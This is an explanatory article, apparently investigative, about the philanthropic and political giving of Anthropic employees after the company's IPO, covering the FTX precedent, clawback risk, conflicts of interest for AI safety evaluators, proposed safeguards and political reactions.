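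GiveWell has expanded its research team from 38 people to 85 in two years (GiveWell, 2026). Its budget is growing faster than its staff, so its average grant will probably have to get larger. It recently granted Malaria Consortium $62.6 million to distribute more than 16 million nets in Nigeria. A grant of that size may not take ten times as long to investigate as one for $6 million.

Others want new organisations. Ransohoff has proposed an equivalent of Y Combinator, the start-up investor, for philanthropic projects. Sceptics reply that founders need money before they can build anything, and that a new charity can rarely use millions of dollars well in its first couple of years. This suggests funding many small projects now and expanding the ones that work, though that may be too slow for donors who want to give quickly.

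The global health adviser who works with AI donors says many of these donors want projects that could spend two or three times as much money next year. He advises charities to prepare a plan with a budget and to hire finance staff and general managers instead of leaving everything to the founders. A charity with 100 employees also needs a monitoring system, because its founders can no longer see for themselves what happens in the field. These steps raise costs before they help anyone, so a charity may look less efficient while it prepares to grow.

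### When every charity asks the same people

If 300 charities each email the same few hundred Anthropic employees once every three months, each employee gets about 23 emails a week, which is roughly what some employees at AI companies say they receive. Each charity has a good reason to write, and a single email is harmless, but with so many writing, charities would need more fundraisers just to compete with each other, and the total given might not rise.

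Indirect requests cause problems too. When someone in a WhatsApp group asked for recommendations to pass on to Anthropic employees, members replied with their own projects, including many that plainly did not fit the request. The adviser who described this admitted he had done the same.

An animal welfare funder warned on the Forum against dishonest fundraising, such as presenting a project to reduce chickens' suffering as climate work because the donor cares about climate change, or asking for a meeting to get "advice" and then requesting money. Donors begin to wonder whether friends at a party want something from them. Because donors may give for decades, a misleading pitch this year could cost every charity money later.

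The funder suggested that charities approach professional fund managers rather than individual employees. That would save everyone time but leave more decisions to a few like-minded advisers. Donors could reduce the problem by naming a fund or adviser to handle requests and setting aside some money for unfamiliar applicants. Friends who raise money for a living could also say so at the start.

### The FTX Future Fund

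Effective altruists have expected a lot of money from one company before. In early 2022, investors valued FTX at $32 billion. That February, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund to support AI safety, biosecurity and other work on humanity's long-term future. They planned to spend at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion.

The fund moved quickly, committing about $132 million to 262 grants and investments by the end of June. It invited open applications and reduced the shortage of reviewers by giving more than 100 outsiders their own budgets to make grants. Some people still miss this openness, because people with unusual ideas could get money without an established funder's approval.

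In early November, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX could not pay them because billions of dollars had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably not honor many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

Recipients still waiting for payment generally got nothing more from the fund, though some had already hired staff or left other jobs. Coefficient Giving, the obvious alternative, paused most new commitments in the same causes while it reconsidered its standards. One person in AI safety recalled that the field ended up with its old level of funding but many more people competing for it, and guessed that hundreds of people had made career decisions they later regretted.

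Recipients who had already been paid faced claims for the money. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, chose to return $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, the group of charities that then included 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, which was everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. There does not seem to be a public total for all recipients.

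#### Why gifts of Anthropic shares are safer

Under US bankruptcy law, an estate can recover money that the bankrupt company gave away in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, if the company meant to cheat its creditors or was insolvent at the time. A charity can't defend itself merely by showing that it acted honestly, because it gave nothing of financial value in return. The Future Fund was less than nine months old when FTX failed, so all its grants fell within the two years.

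When an Anthropic employee donates their own shares, creditors can generally recover them only if the employee was insolvent at the time or meant to cheat the people they owed. A later crash in the share price would not undo the gift, though an employee who had borrowed heavily against their stock could be an exception.

The company's match should be fairly safe as well, because American courts have generally held that a company's own unissued shares are not property its creditors could have claimed. Cash grants from Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would be closer to the FTX case, because creditors might try to recover the money if Anthropic went bankrupt soon after making them.

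Since Anthropic is a real business, the most likely risk is an ordinary fall in its share price. A charity would not have to return money it had already spent, but later donations could be much smaller. A charity that hires people because of a pledge is in much the same position as one that was waiting for a payment from the FTX Future Fund.

### Plans that depend on one share price

Cameron Meyer Shorb of the Wild Animal Initiative told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Having several funders protects a charity only if their money comes from different sources. If ten Anthropic employees support a charity, all ten donors' wealth depends on the same share price. Adding a grant from Coefficient Giving may help less than it seems, because Coefficient Giving's plans also depend on volatile assets.

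Suppose a charity raises its annual budget from $10 million to $30 million because employees have promised it 241,000 shares a year. Those shares would cover the increase at the IPO price of $83, but at the February price of $25.91 they would bring in only $6.2 million, and the charity would have to cut its budget by 46%. The cut could be deeper if its other donors also own technology stocks.

Charities and donor-advised funds can limit this risk by selling shares as soon as they are allowed to. They give up any later gains, but a charity with salaries to pay has more to lose from a crash than to gain from another rise. Donors can help by giving enough cash for two or three years of a new programme before it starts hiring.

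Allardice advises against betting everything on the new money, and some kinds of growth are much easier to reverse than others. If the money stops, a charity that has paid for an extra round of bed nets can skip the next one, though fewer children will be protected from malaria, while a charity that has tripled its permanent staff would have to dismiss most of the people it had just hired.

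## AI safety groups funded by the people they scrutinise

Some nonprofits that test Anthropic's models, or argue about how to regulate the company, could soon get much of their money from its employees. That could affect their work even if no donor asks for anything in return. METR, a leading evaluator of AI systems, refuses all gifts from AI companies' staff, but several other groups have published no rule on such gifts. Groups that refuse the money will find it hard to replace, because AI safety has few other large funders.

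### How donations can shape a field

Suppose an Anthropic engineer wants to fund AI safety. One group develops better tests for AI models, and another campaigns to stop companies from training them. The engineer thinks Anthropic does careful work, so they consider the second group misguided and give to the first. Many colleagues do the same. If both groups start with 50 staff, and the first grows by 40% a year and the second by 10%, the first will have about two-thirds of their combined staff after three years. The field as a whole will have moved towards the donors' opinion without anyone changing their mind.

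Groups also anticipate what donors will like. A director with two good research proposals may pick the one that won't upset next year's donors, and may believe it is the better proposal. Researchers who have friends at Anthropic, or hope to work there, have similar reasons to be cautious even if their group takes no money from Anthropic employees.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in spring 2026 that what matters is whether a group could still publish a finding that would hurt its donors, even if it has no such finding now. The writer predicted that, if the worry is justified, money from Anthropic shares will exceed 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding within five years. If other funding stayed at the roughly $1.6 billion estimated for 2026, Anthropic's donors would pass 40% by giving the field $1.1 billion a year, only a tenth of the middle-case forecast for all their giving.

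The writer also predicted that groups recommending binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than the rest. This is a better test than the share of funding, since a large share doesn't show that anyone has held back a finding. But slower growth wouldn't be conclusive, because donors may also avoid a group whose work is poor.

### A charity that owns Anthropic shares

Donated shares create a more direct conflict. Suppose a charity that studies AI risks receives about 241,000 Anthropic shares, worth $20 million at the IPO price, and can't sell them until spring 2027. The table shows what the charity would lose if the price fell, assuming a researcher costs $250,000 a year.

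| Fall in the share price | Charity's loss | Researchers it could have paid for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200,000 | fewer than 1 |
| 10% | $2 million | 8 |
| 30% | $6 million | 24 |

The charity therefore has a financial incentive not to publish anything that would seriously damage Anthropic. The incentive is fairly weak for most reports, which would hardly affect the share price. The same shares were worth $26.9 million on 2 December and $22.1 million two days later. The incentive is stronger for work that could change the rules for the whole industry, because it might affect the price for years.

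Few charities may end up holding donated shares, since donor-advised funds usually sell them and send charities cash. But a charity that expects employees to give it 60,000 shares a year for four years has nearly the same interest in the share price as one that already holds them. That interest doesn't appear in its accounts, and it can't sell shares it has only been promised.

### Whose money the groups accept

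METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts together made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually much stricter.

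By late 2026 METR had dropped its exception for ordinary employees. It now tells donors that it can't accept gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" cover grants that Anthropic employees recommend from donor-advised funds.

When an employee gives to a pooled fund, the donation is harder to classify because the fund's manager chooses the recipients. METR lists pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy among its supporters. METR also uses a significant amount of free access to AI companies' models in its research. It needs this access to test the models, but a company that provides it could presumably also withdraw it.

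The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses gifts from frontier AI developers and their employees. It also turns down anonymous donations above $10,000, which makes the rule harder to evade.

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, according to its *Funders* page. The work for Anthropic was a small pilot for a new benchmark in 2024. Epoch AI considers editorial independence when choosing partners, and aims to charge them at least as much as industry consultants would, so that it doesn't subsidise them. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it has some financial interest in the industry's success whoever its donors are.

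| | Money from AI companies | Personal gifts from their staff | Other ties or rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses | Refuses | Uses free access to companies' models |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses large anonymous gifts |
| Epoch AI | Accepts for contract work | No stated restriction | Owns some AI stocks |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | Not covered by Transformer's comparison | No published policy in March 2026 | |

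The last three are research nonprofits. They may decide on such gifts case by case, and the lack of a published policy doesn't mean they accept them. But without one, donors and journalists can't check whether the groups follow a rule.

### Anthropic's own rule for outside reviewers

Anthropic wants outside experts to review its Risk Reports, its regular assessments of how dangerous its models are. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bars reviewing organisations, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not have a family or romantic relationship with anyone at Anthropic, or share a home with them.

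The charity with $20 million of shares would therefore have to sell them before it could review a Risk Report. The policy doesn't mention donations from Anthropic's employees, so a group that received half its income from them in cash could argue that it has no financial interest in the company. Somebody would probably object, because the policy also bans conflicts of interest in general and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve each reviewer. Still, Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding a sentence about staff donations.

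Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on this part of the rules, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) why Anthropic requires outside review only at a very high level of AI capability. He wanted reviewers without even the appearance of a conflict of interest, and thought they might be hard to find, partly because his colleagues have social ties to AI safety groups and might donate to them. He also expected that government agencies would not want to comment publicly on one company's practices.

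Employees' donations could therefore make Anthropic harder to check. Each evaluator that accepts a large gift from them becomes a less credible reviewer, and there are few evaluators. However, Karnofsky wrote that there were credible candidates and that a first review was under way.

### The critics' case

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, believes Anthropic's interests already affect who gets funded. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that in 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause in AI development. She concluded that it did this because "they serve Anthropic's interests".

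Open Philanthropy had a conflict of interest, through Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic and Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, but that doesn't prove the conflict decided the outcome. Many people with no stake in Anthropic also thought that a campaign for a pause would fail, and Moskovitz has since called for Anthropic and its rivals to slow down. PauseAI US also has trouble raising money for other reasons. Elmore explained in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that many common sources of charitable funding exclude political organisations like hers.

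A participant in the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's ownership argued that most of the company's stock belongs to people comfortable with building more powerful AI, and so expected their donations to go mainly to inoffensive safety research of the kind AI companies already do. The participant thought such research was unlikely to prevent human extinction.

Another participant replied that Anthropic's leaders seem to want AI to develop somewhat more slowly, and quoted the company's statement that the world should have the option of a pause. The critic conceded that the donors might not want to speed AI up, but argued that they are more optimistic than the critic about making it safe without a pause, and that this would be enough to influence what they fund. This version of the argument is more convincing because it doesn't require donors to be greedy or insincere. But it depends on the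 critic being right that a pause is the best use of money, which is what the two sides disagree about.

The donors' shared assumptions may matter more than their financial stake in Anthropic. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the donors would assume that researchers can solve the problem of controlling very advanced AI, that building better models helps them do it, and that technical work reduces the danger more than activism or regulation. He argued that if these assumptions are wrong, the new money could pull the whole field in the wrong direction.

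Evaluators may share the donors' worldview even if they don't take their money. Karnofsky wrote that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop the basic idea behind safety policies like Anthropic's. METR bans staff donations, which removes a financial conflict, but it would still be assessing a company whose safety rules grew out of an idea METR helped create.

Donors' choice of adviser could add to the problem. In September 2026, Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* described Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and one of the two main expected vehicles for new AI philanthropy. Donors who follow Coefficient Giving's advice are unlikely to favor Elmore's group. Transformer expects groups that want less regulation and faster AI development to miss out too, so funding will probably be biased towards groups with views in between.

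### Why groups might still take the money

Leif Wenar, the Stanford philosopher, argues that AI companies' employees know the subject better than most other donors. They have seen how a company tests a model before release and can recognise a proposal that wouldn't work. But Wenar also warns that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. He thinks the whole industry needs accountability mechanisms, because competition will otherwise make it hard for companies to resist cutting corners.

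Groups that refuse this money may also become more dependent on another funder. Coefficient Giving provided $47.8 million, or 96%, of the roughly $50 million in published amounts on Epoch AI's list of large donations since 2022. Donations from Anthropic's employees could make such a group less dependent on one funder, though the two sources are not entirely separate because Moskovitz has his own connection to Anthropic.

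METR has found other supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. But it is unusually well known, and a new group with the same policy might not survive. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited even METR's recruitment to some degree, because METR competes for researchers with AI companies that offer very high salaries.

Defenders also point out that these are personal gifts. An engineer who gives away $500,000 doesn't speak for Anthropic and may well disagree with its management. One British group that campaigns for a pause will accept money from AI companies' employees. It lets donors stay anonymous to the public, partly because an employee might fear retaliation at work. Outsiders may therefore never learn whether Anthropic's staff fund their employer's critics.

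Anonymity helps if the recipient doesn't know the donor's name either, since it can't do favors for an unknown donor. But outsiders can't verify that the recipient doesn't know. The British group considered this arrangement and rejected it for that reason, and because a charity needs to know enough about its donors to obey the law.

### Evidence from other industries

Nobody seems to have measured whether donations from AI companies' staff change what safety groups publish. The best evidence comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues covered 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by source of funding. Industry-sponsored studies reported favorable results for the product 27% more often than other studies, and reached favorable conclusions 34% more often. Standard measures of study quality did not explain these differences.

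Drug companies have far more control over their research than an Anthropic donor has over a grantee. A company can choose what to compare its drug with, own the data and decide whether to publish. Some of the 27% may be harmless, if companies mostly pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising. But a drug trial has a fixed protocol and countable outcomes, while a judgement about AI risk leaves much more room for opinion.

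Tobacco research is a more extreme case. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health. Of the 31 articles by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that it does not, compared with 13% of the other 75. The authors had much the same research to draw on, so the gap mostly reflects how they interpreted it.

The study can't show whether the money changed the authors' minds or the industry picked people who already agreed with it. Critics fear that Anthropic's donors will do the latter. But tobacco companies deliberately sought defenders, while many of Anthropic's donors sincerely want to find dangers in AI, so the effect of their money should be much smaller. The medical evidence is probably a better guide to its size, and suggests a moderate tilt across many publications that would be very hard to see in any one of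 them.

### Possible safeguards

The simplest safeguard is for a group to sell donated shares as soon as possible. Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity to reduce real or apparent conflicts with METR's work. Groups that review confidential information should sell their shares before they receive that information. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so someone who read an unpublished Risk Report and then sold stock could break insider-trading law. Selling removes the group's interest in the share price, but the group still has a reason to please donors who might give again.

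A limit on each donor does little to stop a group from depending on one company's staff. If a group accepts no more than 5% of its budget from any one person, 20 Anthropic employees could still fund all of it. A limit on the combined total from one company's staff would work better. METR's earlier ceiling of 50% for all AI company employees was a loose version of this. POGO, an American group that investigates the government, is much stricter. It refuses gifts from anyone who stands to benefit financially from its work, and keeps donations from law firms below 1% of its budget.

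Disclosure lets readers judge a conflict of interest. Embarcadero Media, a local news nonprofit, has a *Donor Transparency Policy* under which it names everyone who gives $5,000 or more a year and limits anonymous gifts to 15% of its revenue. AI safety groups could protect donors' privacy by publishing only the percentage of each group's income that comes from each AI company's staff. The groups would have to ask donors where they work, since a grant from a donor-advised fund may arrive without the donor's name.

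Epoch AI announced its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 but didn't reveal until the following month that OpenAI had paid for it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark hadn't known about the funding, and Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open. It now commits to disclosing sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data.

Disclosing donors can also give opponents grounds for criticism. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* drew attention to the donors behind Tarbell's journalism fellowships, even though the fellows have complete editorial independence. Refusing AI companies' money didn't protect Tarbell, because the complaint was about money from AI critics.

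Donors could instead pay into a *blind pool*, whose managers choose the recipients without telling them whose money they are getting. A group would then have no particular donor to please. The managers would need conflict-of-interest rules, perhaps like those at Coefficient Giving, whose grant investigators must list relevant relationships and financial interests and update the list at least once a year. But if nearly all the money came from Anthropic's staff, every recipient would know to avoid offending them, so the pool would work much better with several unrelated sources of money.

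An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that this arrangement can work. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories over two years. In a randomly selected group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports. The auditors in this group were 80% less likely than other auditors to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions.

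The researchers introduced all these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from the pool. Measurements of smoke are also much easier to repeat than measurements of the risk that an AI model will deceive its developers. The closest equivalent would be for a pool to pay two unconnected teams to assess the same model and publish both reports.

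## Political giving and the political reaction

Anthropic's employees gave at least $5.3 million to AI-related political groups and candidates before the November 2026 midterm elections. They have promised charities thousands of times as much, partly because tax law and the company's match favor charities. Some donors think this leaves too little money for influencing AI policy. Critics in politics and the press also object to the charitable giving, because of the donors' beliefs or the power it gives them.

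### Why charities get most of the money

Donors to a 501(c)(3) charity can get a tax deduction and Anthropic's match. The charity can study policy and do limited lobbying, but it can't support a candidate. A 501(c)(4) group can lobby freely and spend part of its budget on elections, but its donors get neither benefit. People who give to campaigns or super PACs don't get them either. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with a candidate.

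Employees who give shares to a 501(c)(4) group avoid capital gains tax, according to a correction in Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, but those who fund a campaign do not.

The table uses the earlier example of a Californian employee with $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing. Selling them would leave the employee $629,000 after tax. The cost of each gift is $629,000 minus what the employee ends up with after making it.

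| Recipient | Recipient gets | Cost to the employee | Received per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, three-for-one match | $4 million | $183,000 | $22 |
| Charity, one-for-one match | $2 million | $183,000 | $11 |
| 501(c)(4) group | $1 million | $629,000 | $1.59 |
| Campaign or super PAC | $629,000 | $629,000 | $1 |

An early hire should therefore prefer a lobbying group only if a dollar does about 14 times as much good there as at a charity. For an employee who can't use the deduction, the threshold is still four times because of the match.

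One Anthropic employee wrote on a public forum that they had made a legally binding pledge to give half their equity to 501(c)(3) charities, the most the company would match. They now think this may have been a mistake, because political giving could be worth more than the tax advantages and the match.

That could be true if AI safety charities are about to receive billions of dollars while a few groups with small budgets try to influence laws that would bind the whole industry. But an employee can give to both charities and campaigns. In the example, the deduction saves the employee $446,000 in tax, which they could give to campaigns, or 71% of what they could have given by selling the shares. Early hires also keep at least half of their grant outside the match, and the employee who had doubts expects to give away most of that half as well.

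It is also unclear whether election spending was short of money. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, "pro-safety" super PACs had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $22 million by groups that favor lighter regulation. Lobbying and advocacy groups outside the election cycle may be worse off, since many charitable funders won't support them. But they need far less money than a malaria programme, so a handful of rich employees could replace the money that the match steers elsewhere.

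### Employees' campaign donations

In March 2026, Transformer's tracker, which is based on Federal Election Commission filings, showed $401,250 from Anthropic employees to four candidates: Alex Bores of New York, Scott Wiener of California, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. A later count, from between late July and the election, shows $674,562 for the same four and also covers AI-related groups and three more candidates.

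| Recipient | Type | Employees' donations |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Super PAC supporting both parties | $3.15 million |
| Dream NYC | Super PAC supporting Bores | $790,000 |
| Seven candidates, all Democrats | Campaigns | $780,000 |
| AnthroPAC | Anthropic's PAC, funded by its staff | $360,000 |
| Defending Our Values | Super PAC supporting Republicans | $105,000 |
| Jobs and Democracy | Super PAC supporting Democrats | $100,000 |
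| **Total** | | **$5.29 million** |

Six people gave nearly four-fifths of this. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and the researcher Daniel Ziegler gave all the money that Dream NYC received from employees. The other four are researchers or engineers.

The gifts to campaigns came from more people, because federal law limits each donor to $7,000 per candidate, half for the primary and half for the general election. Bores's $263,000 must have come from at least 38 employees. Campaigns value this "hard money" because they control how to spend it. Transformer found that Anthropic's staff had made 302 donations, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March. The average was over $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors, far fewer than the half of the staff who take part in the charitable match.

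The tracker leaves out quite a lot:

- It counts only recipients linked to AI. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, reports that Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC.
- It doesn't cover state politics. As Beale (2026), in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, reports, employees gave that money while the state's lawmakers were considering AI safety rules.
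- It can't show gifts to 501(c)(4) groups, which don't have to name their donors.
- It misses donations from the last weeks of the campaign.

It may also overstate what Bores could spend. He lost his primary in June, so his campaign generally had to refund or reassign anything donors gave for the general election.

Brown's donations show that the staff don't all share the same politics. His few earlier federal gifts went to Democrats, though, including $2,900 in 2022 to Carrick Flynn, a candidate with wealthy backers in effective altruism. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, calls the change conveniently timed. Brown's new gifts came as Anthropic was trying to repair its relationship with the Trump administration. Filings can't show whether he changed his mind or wanted to help the company, and both could be true.

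The money's effect is hard to determine. Bores lost even though both Anthropic's staff and Public First's network supported him. CNBC reported that Public First Action's other candidates had all won up to that point, but so had nearly all those backed by its main opponent, Leading the Future. When both sides mostly support likely winners, a high success rate is weak evidence of influence.

After the midterms, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that pro-safety PACs had "won big" and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. He also thought AI had not decided most people's votes. The donations may still have mattered by making politicians less afraid of the industry's money, an effect that election results alone can't measure.

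Employees made all these gifts before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. By the 2028 elections, they will be able to sell nearly all of their vested stock. If they sold 0.1% of their $232 billion to donate to super PACs, they would raise $232 million before tax, more than four times what all AI-related super PACs had spent by June 2026.

### The company's gifts to Public First Action

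Anthropic itself has given $40 million to Public First Action, half in February 2026 and half in July. The group is a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards and is tied to Public First, Defending Our Values, and Jobs and Democracy. According to Anthropic (2026), the group can't use either donation to help or oppose candidates at any level of government.

For two months, most of the press believed otherwise. News outlets reported that the February donation would help pay for election advertising, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected them. Anthropic disclosed the limit in April, after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains. At that point the company mentioned only federal elections. (The ban doesn't stop a contractor's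 employees from giving their own money.)

The restriction still allows advertising that comes close to campaigning. Public First Action ran an advertisement that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urged people to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement didn't tell viewers how to vote, so it doesn't necessarily count as political activity under tax rules.

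Anthropic's money can also help with elections indirectly, despite the restriction on its use. A 501(c)(4) group can't make elections its main activity, and lawyers usually take this to mean that it must spend less than half its money on them. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost as much of other donors' money on elections under that rule.

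Anthropic's employees have funded some of the political spending that the company can't. The Public First super PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and staff, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The tracker's figure suggests they gave more than nine-tenths of it. Anthropic says its employees make political donations "as private citizens", which is legally true. But the chief executive is one of the largest donors, so voters may see little difference between the employees' donations and the company's.

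### The attack on effective altruism

The Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism. Olson reports that it has focused on the movement's least familiar ideas, including its concern for animals and its attempts to compare the value of different lives. In October, Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, quoted a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei wrote that an adult's death is "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death", and listed this among the "insane beliefs" of people at Anthropic.

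The quotation comes from Amodei's guest post for GiveWell about his own donations. To compare a charity that mostly vaccinates infants with one that mostly treats adults with tuberculosis, a donor needs some view, even an unspoken one, of how preventing an infant's death compares with preventing an adult's. Under Amodei's weighting, a charity that saves three infants does at least as much good as one that saves one adult.

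Many people would reject his numbers, and they could cite a common method in health economics that counts years of life lost and so treats an infant's death as worse. But in 2010, the World Health Organization's standard measure of disease also gave a year of young adult life more weight than a year of infancy. The WHO later dropped that weighting, which many researchers had criticised.

Budowich also has a political interest in the argument. He leads a group that planned to spend $100 million, and Transformer mentions it with Leading the Future as a source of money on the opposite side from Public First. His attack may not reflect the president's current view, since Trump had said by early October that he liked Amodei.

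A more substantial accusation is that the company benefits from the rules its employees support. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in October 2025 that Anthropic was using fear of AI to shape regulation in its own favor. On this view, strict rules hurt small competitors more than a company with thousands of staff, and donations to pro-regulation candidates are a business investment.

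Donations by OpenAI's employees are some evidence against this. They gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted him to lose, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026). Workers at a rival company had no reason to help Anthropic, so concern about AI probably explains much of the giving at both companies. Anthropic's employees also gave $28,600 to Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan who called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI, though they may have donated before he took that position.

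### Reputation and private power

In *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, Pillai (2026) argues that AI companies give money away because they expect the public to hate them for causing unemployment and building data centres. He calls this "a form of reputation management", and criticises Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and Elon Musk's promise of shares for American children. The argument fits the fund fairly well, because Anthropic announced it a month before the IPO and still controls the money. It fits employees' gifts less well, because many employees committed their shares when they joined, and most of them have received no publicity for it.

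The philosopher Kathleen Stock focuses more on the donors' motives. In *Effective Altruism’s big payday* (2026), she writes that people who judge actions by their consequences can easily persuade themselves that what benefits them is good for everyone. She also mentions a former employee who recalls being asked in his Anthropic job interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He wasn't sure whether the job depended on his answer. He said yes, but resigned before he received any shares. If interviewers often asked this, the high participation in the match may partly reflect whom Anthropic hired and what candidates thought it wanted to hear.

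Giving the shares away doesn't fully answer Stock's objection. An employee who has promised stock to charity still wants its price to rise, now for moral as well as selfish reasons. The employee who doubted their pledge accepted this, but argued that their own shares make little difference. They said their colleagues plan to give far larger sums to similar causes, so they would want Anthropic to succeed even if they owned no shares themselves. They thought friends and colleagues were a much stronger source of bias. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that outsiders had reason to be sceptical. I think the influence of friends and colleagues makes the problem look worse, because an employee can't escape the conflict by selling their shares.

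Other critics worry about the donors' power, even if the donors are sincere. A few thousand people at one company could decide which AI risks get studied and which laws have well-funded supporters, while taxpayers cover much of the cost of the charitable gifts. A commenter quoted by Transformer warned that opponents could portray the groups that take this money as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". Bores's political rivals have already made a similar attack, using Public First's support to accuse him of serving billionaires.

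Defenders answer that the money would rarely be used more democratically otherwise. If employees kept their shares, they would have just as much private power and charities would have less money. One reader of Transformer's article asked why anyone should worry about billions of dollars going to carefully vetted charities that could save millions of lives. That is a strong reply for bed nets, which hardly anyone opposes, but a weaker one for AI policy, where the donors' opponents also claim to be acting in the public interest.

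Defenders can also argue that the political giving only balances the other side's money. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million from donors including Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. But Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group received no new donations in the third quarter, and that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested. If the industry's opponents keep outspending it, this defence will become less convincing.

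### Bills that would affect these donors

A 2021 bill shows how Congress could restrict this kind of giving, though it did not single out Anthropic's donors. Senators Angus King and Chuck Grassley introduced it to tighten the rules for donor-advised funds. Donors would have received an immediate deduction only if their accounts paid out within 15 years, and those who gave private shares would have had to wait for the deduction until the fund sold them. Congress did not pass the bill.

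In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to raise the tax on the investment income of the largest private foundations from 1.39% to 10%, but the Senate removed the increase from the final law. If a co-founder had put $16 billion into a foundation that earned 5% a year, the foundation would have paid the top rate, and its annual tax would have risen from about $11 million to $80 million. Because the increase would not have applied to donor-advised funds, it would have given the co-founders another reason to use them.
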